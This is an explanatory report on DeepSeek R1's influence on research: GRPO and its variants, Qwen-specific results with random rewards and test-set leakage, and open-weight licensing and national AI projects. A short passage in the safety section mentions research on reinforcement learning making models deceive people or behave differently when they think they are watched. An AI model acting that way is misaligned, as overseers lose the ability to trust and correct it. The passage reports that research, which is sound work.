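R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, 32 questions at a time. No ordinary university could do that with a model as large as V3. But the method also works on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek published distilled models of about that size, partly so researchers could study them.

### From one paper to a research field

Researchers began trying to replicate R1 within days of its release. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists in its references replication projects that were under way at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and at Hugging Face by the end of January 2025.

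DeepSeek had described the method but withheld the training data and many of the settings, so much of the early work tried to fill those gaps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a review of the results that spring, lists 16 public datasets for this kind of training. Seven came from Chinese companies and universities, and the rest from groups such as Microsoft, the University of Illinois and a laboratory in Tübingen. Fourteen mainly cover mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer, and the other two cover general subjects.

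Zhang and colleagues also compare 15 models that other teams trained with reinforcement learning. At least 13 started from a Qwen model or from one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen, and this reliance on Qwen later caused problems for some findings. Five started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. Sharing a starting model makes sense for each team because differences in their scores are then more likely to come from their methods, but it also gives the next team a reason to use Qwen.

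The algorithms varied much more. Five of the 15 used plain GRPO, three used the older PPO, and seven used something else, often a modified GRPO. Two of the modifications became well known:

- Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong. In the four-answer example, the advantages become ±0.5.
- DAPO, from ByteDance, skips questions where all the answers are right or all are wrong. It also raises the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely answers can gain probability faster.

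By August 2025, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reported that most RLVR systems used GRPO. That October, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributed GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. Alibaba's Qwen team had already proposed a successor in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In June 2026, the textbook-style *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) called R1's training process the de facto reference for reasoning models.

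Researchers now study GRPO itself. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites papers called "GRPO is secretly a process reward model" and "It takes two: Your GRPO is secretly DPO". Statisticians are interested too. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, includes the question of when a simple right-or-wrong reward carries enough information and when a model needs richer examples.

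Low cost was part of the appeal, and even critics worked on the questions that R1 had made easy to study. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that many of the field's reported gains are provisional. It still studies RLVR, because open-weight models and checkable answers made the trade-offs fairly cheap to measure.

None of these sources counts how many papers use GRPO each year, and surveys of reinforcement learning naturally find many that do. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the most popular papers on the company's site come largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Qwen. This is weak evidence about science as a whole, but it suggests that people read about Chinese laboratories' methods as well as downloading their weights.

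### PyTorch, TensorFlow and verl

Software is often harder to replace than a model. With common libraries, researchers can switch from Llama to Qwen just by changing a name in a settings file, but switching to another training framework usually means rewriting the program.

Most academic researchers moved from Google's TensorFlow to Facebook's PyTorch around 2020. Both tools handle the basic work of training models, and both come from American companies, so the United States still supplied the default. That has not changed with the rise of Chinese models. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), for example, describes experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B that ran on PyTorch and two Nvidia GPUs. Baidu has a Chinese alternative called PaddlePaddle, but Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models for PyTorch.

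China's influence is greater in the more specialised software for reinforcement learning. This kind of training is awkward to program because the model must write thousands of answers, a checker must score them, and the training software must then update the weights, often on the same GPUs. It is also awkward because writing answers and updating the weights work best with the weights laid out differently in memory. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a team from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, describes a system that coordinates these stages from one central program while many smaller programs do the work. The team published the system as verl, four months before R1.

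When R1 appeared, researchers who wanted to try its method could already use verl, a free library. ByteDance's DAPO team then released training code that runs on verl, so anyone who wanted to build on DAPO had a reason to learn verl too. The library has since moved from ByteDance's account on the code-sharing site GitHub to a separate one. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, a systems paper from November 2026, cites it at the new account.

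It is hard to say how widely people use verl. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes it alongside at least six other tools, including LlamaRL, but gives no user numbers for any of them. Citation counts would miss many users, because people often run a library without citing it. There is good evidence that verl matters to this field, but not that it dominates the field the way PyTorch dominates training in general. Because verl runs on PyTorch, a laboratory that uses a Chinese model and this Chinese training library still depends on American software.

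### Would it have happened anyway?

R1 may only have sped up work already under way. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and said it was trained with reinforcement learning. In November the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024), where it trained open models with PPO on mathematics and on instructions that a program could check. Moonshot's Kimi team reported similar gains from large-scale reinforcement learning in the same month as R1. Stanford HAI notes that AI scientists around the world already knew some of DeepSeek's methods.

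GRPO wasn't the only alternative to PPO that needed less compute. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several parallel algorithms. One, from researchers at the Canadian company Cohere, appeared in the same month as *DeepSeekMath* and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, it gives advantages of about +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67, which push the model in the same directions as GRPO. GRPO also wasn't essential, since three of the 15 models that Zhang and colleagues compare used plain PPO.

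This is a strong argument that someone would soon have published an open reasoning model trained on checkable answers, but a weaker argument that the release made no difference. OpenAI hadn't published o1's weights or training method, so outside researchers could only guess how it worked. Some popular guesses involved searching through many possible solutions, or training a second model to score every step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that they had failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes these failures in its reconstruction of how R1 was developed. Publishing a failure can save other teams months of work, but it can also discourage them from pursuing an idea that might have worked with more effort.

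Researchers could also check R1. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). The closed laboratories may well have had better methods at the time, but nobody outside could build on them.

The best evidence that R1 changed researchers' choices comes from Ai2, an American laboratory. GRPO had been public for nine months when Ai2 published Tülu 3, but Ai2 used PPO. On 12 February 2025, about three weeks after R1 came out, Ai2 released a new version of its 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, still based on Meta's Llama 3.1 but trained with GRPO. According to the project's log, *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the new version beat the old one in almost all of Ai2's tests. Ai2 may have started that work before R1 came out, so this isn't proof. But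 it already had the idea, the code and a working alternative, and it still moved to DeepSeek's algorithm.

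## Findings that hold for only one model family

By mid-2025, so many experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) started from Qwen models, and so few teams repeated them on other models, that researchers could mistake a quirk of Qwen for a fact about reinforcement learning.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that results from a single model family can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics, using rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Some of these rewards improved the model almost as much as rewards for correct answers did.

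### Coin tosses as rewards

The team, mostly at the University of Washington and Ai2, trained the model with GRPO on the same problems each time and changed only the reward rule. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the known solution | 29.1 |
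| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put something in the answer box | 13.8 |

The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is less strange than it looks, because a plausible wrong answer often comes from mostly sound working and requires the model to finish a calculation. Random rewards are harder to explain because they contain no information about the answers. The model still improved a great deal when only one answer in a thousand earned a random reward, and it stayed the same only when no answer earned one.

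Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with correct rewards, but the other rewards changed its score by between −6.4 and +0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8%, gained about 7 points with correct rewards, and got worse with random or incorrect ones.

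Shao and colleagues also retested two methods recently published by other researchers. One rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the other trains it on a single problem. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen but often did nothing for Llama or OLMo. They also list ten recent papers whose conclusions rest mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those papers may still be right, but if random rewards can raise a model's score by 21 points, a 20-point gain on that model is poor evidence that a new reward works.

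### Clipping and the Python habit

In theory, random rewards should have no effect. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so random rewards make any kind of answer more likely as often as they make it less likely. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalised ones are then right too.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which in these experiments applied to each token separately, with a limit of 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, training can lower it but not raise it further, and the reverse holds after a fall of more than 20%. With random rewards, the rule therefore tends to pull a token's probability back when it has moved past either limit.

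That pull works in only one direction for tokens the model already strongly prefers. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull its probability back up after a fall. A token at 0.5 can be pulled back from both 0.4 and 0.6. Over hundreds of steps, the model should increasingly favor the tokens it already preferred.

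Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a very simple problem, a choice between two equally good options. Training with GRPO moved the model towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, while training with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, didn't.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these existing preferences was for writing Python. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and then wrote down its output, 10.816653826391969, although it had no means of running any code. It went on to give the exact answer, 3√13. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python. It got 60.9% of those right, against 28.0% of the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

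Training made the model write Python in its answers much more often. With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing Python reached about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Across the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems where it had switched from plain language to code.

The team tested whether the code itself was helping by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. A version of OLMo 2 already used Python in 98% of its answers but did worse with code than without, so reinforcing what a model already does can help some models and hurt others.

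Python can't fully explain the gain, though. When the team withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the incorrect reward still worked just as well on MATH-500. Other changes, such as less repetition, may account for some of the gain.

The evidence on clipping is less clear. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps, but results varied widely and some runs did well by chance. The team left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, then named clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

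### Did Qwen know the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the results with random and incorrect rewards, so the effect is in little doubt. They think Qwen's training data included the test questions.

To check, they gave models only the first part of each MATH-500 problem to complete. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

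| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the problem. Qwen could do this for the older tests but not for the two newer ones, as one would expect if the older problems were in its training data. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. They don't accuse Alibaba of cheating. Public code repositories contain these problems and their solutions, and removing every copy from trillions of tokens of web text is hard.

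They also wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, such as long sums of fractions and powers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these problems when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding the model for wrong answers made its performance collapse.

In this account clipping still matters, but it strengthens memorised answers instead of a Python habit. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model could have learned both from the same pages. Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suspects in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen was trained on test problems with the numbers changed. That would explain why it does well with new numbers but stops writing code when someone rewords the question.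 Lambert still likes the Qwen models, but finds them "messier to do science on". Nobody outside Alibaba can settle the matter because the company hasn't published the training data.

The memorisation test is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that this caused the gains, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model. For example, writing a program helps organise a geometry problem, but it helps much less with multiplying awkward fractions if the program can't be run.

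Shao and colleagues' own results on newer problems also suggest leakage. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That test has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

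### Gains without Qwen and without clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved more with clipping switched off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because with random rewards the larger part points in random directions and mostly cancels out, while a small bias can add up. The unclipped runs are better evidence, although they conflict with what Shao and colleagues usually saw, and both teams agree that such runs vary widely.

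Chen and colleagues also improved a Llama model with random rewards. Without clipping, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, then its performance collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. They conclude that leaked questions can't explain the gains, but this model is a poor test of that claim because, by their own account, both its Llama base and the DeepSeek model it was distilled from show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

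They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, which produces fewer wrong answers for the coin toss to reward. (One of the researchers works for Alibaba. Four of the *Spurious Rewards* researchers list Ai2, which makes OLMo, as an affiliation.)

In autumn 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a better test using OLMo 2, for which Ai2 has published many intermediate versions. The researchers compared a version from the end of general pretraining with one trained on a further 5 billion tokens from a more selective mix with more task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards and tested them on newly generated problems.

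When trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Both models had the same answers and the same coin flips, so the difference came from something in the later model that made it respond better to training.

In one set of 16 runs, the later model gained an average of 4.5 points, but one run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%. The benefit of random rewards therefore seems to depend largely on chance, with better odds for some models than for others. A paper that reports only one or two runs can easily overstate or understate the effect.

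In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised another OLMo 2 version's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Random tokens have no answer that could have leaked, so leakage can't be the full explanation. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast.

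These results probably depend on how much relevant material a model saw before reinforcement learning, and model family seems to be only a rough guide to that. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which Llama, after further pretraining on mathematics, responded to RLVR much as Qwen does. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also links conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well a model matches the task.

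### Baselines that were too low

Some of the gains may have been much smaller than they looked because the reported starting scores were wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared each model's reported starting score with Alibaba's own figures or with standardised tests. In most of the papers, the reported score was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly.

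A test can underrate a model if the model puts the right answer in a form that the checking program can't read, runs out of space before it finishes, or generates text at an unsuitable randomness setting. If reinforcement learning then teaches the model to use the expected format, its score rises without its mathematics improving. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed wording around each question, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it had without the template.

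In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team replaced Qwen's default prompt with the kind of meaningless placeholder text designers use to fill a page. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 19.4 points without any training.

That puts the untrained model at about 68.8%, compared with 70.8% after training on random rewards and 78.5% after training on correct ones. From this higher starting point, random rewards added about 2 points and correct rewards about 10. The comparison is rough because the trained models might also do better with another prompt. Still, it suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards and that random rewards mostly made up for a bad prompt.

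The critique therefore weakens the headline figure of 21.4 points, but it gives researchers more reason to distrust gains on a single model. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual test answers, so others can find such mistakes without repeating the training.

### Testing on a second family

Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several models with different pretraining. In June 2025 they wrote that future research "should possibly be validated on diverse models". The 2026 version drops the "possibly", and the ICML conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends including a run with spurious rewards as a control. Wu and colleagues also recommend using several model series, along with tests that can't have leaked.

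Some researchers test their methods on a second model family. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, developed mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, for training models that search for information. The researchers also tried it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the average score rose from 51.2 to 54.3 between steps 100 and 300. With ordinary GRPO, Llama's score fell from 52.3 to 44.4 over the same period, a drop that a study of Qwen alone would have missed.

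*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares two Qwen-based models with two Llama-based ones, all trained on their own majority answers. The Llama base model broke down by step 40 and the Qwen base model at about step 200. In both families, the version first trained on worked examples held up better.

Other researchers still use only one model family. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) has a very general title, but its experiments focus on Qwen2.5. The researchers acknowledge this in their limitations section, but readers can easily miss it.

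A list of model names can also make a study look more varied than it is. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Mistral as four families, but its DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Three of the four families start from Alibaba's weights, so only Mistral is an independent check. Distilled Llama models raise a similar problem because they were trained on DeepSeek's reasoning outputs.

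These examples show that researchers know about the recommendation but follow it unevenly. Nobody seems to have counted how many reinforcement learning papers test more than one family. Dunivin separates papers that use one family from papers that use several, but for science as a whole rather than for reinforcement learning.

Cost is probably the main obstacle to testing on more models. Shao and colleagues tested five rewards on ten models, which takes at least 50 training runs, far more than most academic teams can afford. A random-reward control needs only one extra run on a model the team already uses, so teams have less excuse for leaving it out. But random rewards can do well or badly by luck, so a single control run could also mislead.

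### Safety and interpretability

Results in safety research could depend on the model in the same way, since a model's existing habits may also affect whether it deceives people or behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. The evidence for this is limited. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning can make models behave differently under oversight, reproduced its main result fully on one of three other models and partly on another, and doesn't claim that the result would hold for every model.

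There is just as little evidence on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect of spurious rewards to particular layers that switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. If that account is right, a model that never saw the test questions might not have such a switch. Two studies are too few to show how often findings in these fields fail to carry over to other model families. Until someone checks, neither a warning sign nor a reassuring result found in Qwen can be assumed to apply to Llama.

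## Dependence on releases that may stop

Researchers can test a finding on a second model family only while someone publishes one, and an open licence doesn't oblige a developer to publish its next model. Researchers had often used Meta's Llama models to check results from Qwen, but in April 2026 Meta kept its new flagship closed. By late August, Moonshot and Alibaba were requiring large hosting companies to negotiate before selling access to those developers' biggest models. Meta has since returned to open releases, and most Chinese models are still free to download, but researchers had no say in any of these decisions.

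### Why companies give models away

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. American programmers gradually adopted these, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Interconnected, the source for this history, attributes Moonshot's quick rise partly to openness. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, says more generally that a popular open model brings start-ups engineers and investors as well as customers. MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its open models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Moonshot is the better evidence because it released both closed and open models, although its later models were also more capable.

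Publishing the weights also lets hosting companies serve customers when the developer lacks the computing power to do so. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese start-ups have limited access to chips, so they struggle to serve users and train their next models at the same time.

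Other companies give models away to raise demand for products that people use with them, which economists call complements. Nvidia sells the processors that models run on, and it designed its Nemotron 3 models for its own hardware. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that people who use its Qwen models may bring it business. Meta's case is a little different because it earns its money from advertising and loses little by giving models away. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from a European think tank, says Meta has an interest in making AI so cheap and common that closed competitors suffer.

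*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, lists five reasons for the Chinese releases. Three are motives: prestige, undercutting American companies' revenue, and spreading Chinese cloud services. The other two, low training costs and state-backed capital, explain how the companies can afford to give the models away.

### What governments want from it

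Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by committing China to open source. He also promised to provide AI as an "international public good" and launched an international AI organisation based in Shanghai (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that a cheap, downloadable model as good as Kimi K3 supports both China's diplomacy and its attempt to set international rules.

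Luong also sees the Chinese government's support for open AI as part of a long effort to rely less on foreign software. In the early 2000s, the government paid for Red Flag Linux, which was meant to replace Microsoft Windows.

The US government has similar aims. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note that the US and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models. They see these models as a source of soft power, or influence through attraction instead of force or payment. They want the United States to support its open-model developers more strongly, adjust its export controls and give companies incentives to use permissive licences.

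It is unclear how much influence a country gains from a release. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American services had 93% of visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025, just after Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads. Website visits mostly reflect consumers, so they are weak evidence about laboratories, but they show that downloads don't automatically bring a country a larger audience.

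Some of these motives will probably last longer than others. A start-up that is already famous gains less from giving away its best model, and one that gets more processors can serve its own customers. Nvidia's motive should last as long as it sells chips.

Beijing's support for open-weight releases is less certain than Xi's promise suggests. Interconnects describes the speech as a very direct commitment to open source. Webster points out that Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to stay controllable, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Webster's reading seems better because it accounts for the whole speech. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to do so, since it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese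 interests might.

### What stops and what stays

Users who download a model's published weights have their own copy, which the developer can't switch off. The table compares what users lose when a company shuts down a closed model with what they lose when a developer stops publishing new models, assuming they saved the files of earlier ones.

| | Closed service ends | Open-weight releases end | Fully open releases end |
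|---|---|---|---|
| Using the current model | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Rerunning old experiments | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Training the model further | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Fixing faults | Lost | Users can adjust the finished weights | Users can also correct the data and train again |
| Newer versions | Lost | Only from another developer | Anyone with enough computing power can continue the series |

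A saved model works as well as it did at release, but it falls behind as newer models improve. CFG cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. A team still using one of these open-weight models a year after its release will be about 15 months behind, assuming closed models keep improving at the same pace. The model also lacks information about events after its training. This hardly matters for an experiment on how models learn arithmetic, but a ministry that wants a chatbot for current tax rules will have to keep supplying new information.

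Users can do much of the maintenance themselves, and vLLM's automated tests help keep even the outdated OPT-125M working. Old models that nobody tests this way may stop working with new software, and researchers who want to keep using them then have to preserve the old software too.

New licence terms apply only to new models. Moonshot's conditions for Kimi K3, for example, do not affect a copy of Kimi K2 that someone downloaded in 2025.

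### Meta closes and reopens

Meta began to move away from open-weight releases with Llama 4. In April 2025 it released two of the models, Scout and Maverick, but withheld the most powerful, Behemoth. By the end of the year, the press was reporting that Meta's next model, code-named Avocado, would be closed. Luong attributes the change partly to concern that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories had used Llama to improve their own models.

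Meta released Avocado in April 2026 as Muse Spark. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta would keep the model proprietary but hoped to make later versions open. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited safety, saying that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from the closed Muse model. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that the United States should compete with Chinese open models instead of restricting them. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that Meta also had a commercial motive,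 since its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors.

Meta had also promised to open its most advanced model then on the market, and in October it published a version with 816 billion weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training and that the model met Meta's thresholds for release. The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary.

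Llama lost ground in research during the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. The closure can't be the only reason, because Llama 4 was already too large for most university teams to train.

The new models only partly solve that problem. Training all the weights of Muse Glimmer takes at least six 80-gigabyte GPUs, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B. Muse Spark Open takes 164. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is useful for studying what the model does but doesn't let a small laboratory retrain it.

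### Newer Chinese licences

The Chinese developers still publish weights but have changed the licence terms for some of their largest models. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the licences. Willison quotes Moonshot's licence.

| Model | Main condition on commercial use |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models, and have over $20 million in yearly revenue, need a separate agreement |
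| MiniMax M2.7 | No commercial use |
| MiniMax M3 | Revenue threshold of $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Large commercial platforms need a separate agreement |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None (Apache 2.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (MIT) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None (MIT) |

Moonshot's threshold counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, regardless of how much of it comes from Kimi. Huxiu gives the example of a start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models and needs no agreement. A cloud company with $10 billion in sales needs one even if it has not yet earned anything from K3.

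These terms mostly don't restrict researchers. Companies can use K3 internally for free, and even MiniMax's strict M2.7 licence allowed non-commercial research at universities and non-profits, according to BestHub. Alibaba kept the permissive licence for its 27-billion-weight model, which is much closer in size to the models academics use than its flagship is. MiniMax also loosened its terms between M2.7 and M3, so not every change has made licences stricter.

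The companies have reason to seek more revenue. In December 2025, Stanford HAI called the long-term viability of their business strategies uncertain. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese laboratories could charge cloud platforms to host their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot has held talks with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean about taking up to 30% of the revenue from K3.

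So far the clauses have mainly strengthened developers' position in negotiations. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to AI models, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below any of the thresholds. None of the developers has yet reported significant income from the new terms.

Researchers who rent models could still be affected. Soon after Moonshot published K3, seven companies were offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so competition had not yet made it cheaper. A permissive licence doesn't guarantee low prices either. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the MIT License but raised its own peak-hour prices by 350%. The licence lets anyone offer the model for less, but Huxiu thinks DeepSeek can run it more cheaply than its rivals.

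The contracts also create a legal risk. Interconnected explains that an American court might treat downloading free weights as an exchange of information, which the government would find hard to ban. A contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, and sanctions could forbid it. Laboratories that rent K3 from an American host could therefore lose access even if Moonshot wants to keep supplying it.

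### National models on foreign weights

Governments have more at stake than a laboratory that can change models between papers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, with data to January 2026. Of the 139 projects, 50 develop language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen train a model from scratch, 19 adapt existing open weights, and four do both.

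The 23 projects that use existing weights name 36 base models between them, because some use several.

| Base model | Developer's country | Uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | United States | 14 | ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), TAIDE (Taiwan), Krikri (Greece), Latam-GPT (Chile) |
| Mistral and Mixtral | France | 7 | BgGPT (Bulgaria), PLLuM (Poland), Danish Foundation Models |
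| Gemma | United States | 6 | – |
| Qwen | China | 5 | SEA-LION (Singapore), K2-Think (United Arab Emirates) |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | United States | 3 | – |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models for national projects, at a time when most new derivatives on Hugging Face were built on Qwen. National projects take longer than a typical derivative, and many chose their base model while Llama was ahead. Meta's move to closed models in April 2026 therefore mattered more to them than to the average researcher.

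Qwen was catching up, with four new projects using it in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the Emirates. A fifth, SEA-LION, may also belong to 2025. Chavez counts it as an earlier case because the project began in late 2023, but its Qwen-based version came out two years later. Chavez calculates that Chinese weights could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if Qwen keeps gaining one project every three months. That is a guess based on four projects, and Chavez notes that Alibaba might close its models before then. No new project chose Mistral after Poland announced PLLuM in February 2025.

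Most of these governments also publish their own weights. Of the 50 projects, 26 have released models under permissive licences, 11 have released them under restrictive ones, and six have promised a release. If Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing, developers could build on some of these models instead, though the models would probably be weaker outside their own languages.

### What the alternatives have delivered

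Fully open models offer the best protection if a developer changes its plans, because other teams can repeat the training and continue from there. OLMo has already been useful in research, since Mao and colleagues' work on random rewards depended on its published intermediate versions.

Switzerland's Apertus shows that public institutions can train such a model too. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the smaller suits an academic budget. But few governments have adapted fully open models made by others. The families in the table account for 35 of the 36 base models that Chavez counted, and none of those families is fully open. Repeating the training is also expensive, so the freedom to continue a series is most useful to organisations with a large computing centre.

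The goal of the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is for American laboratories to build open models that can compete with China's. The project's main contribution so far is Lambert and Brand's data on adoption. In March 2026, Luong found no American initiative with the scale or coordination of China's state-backed effort.

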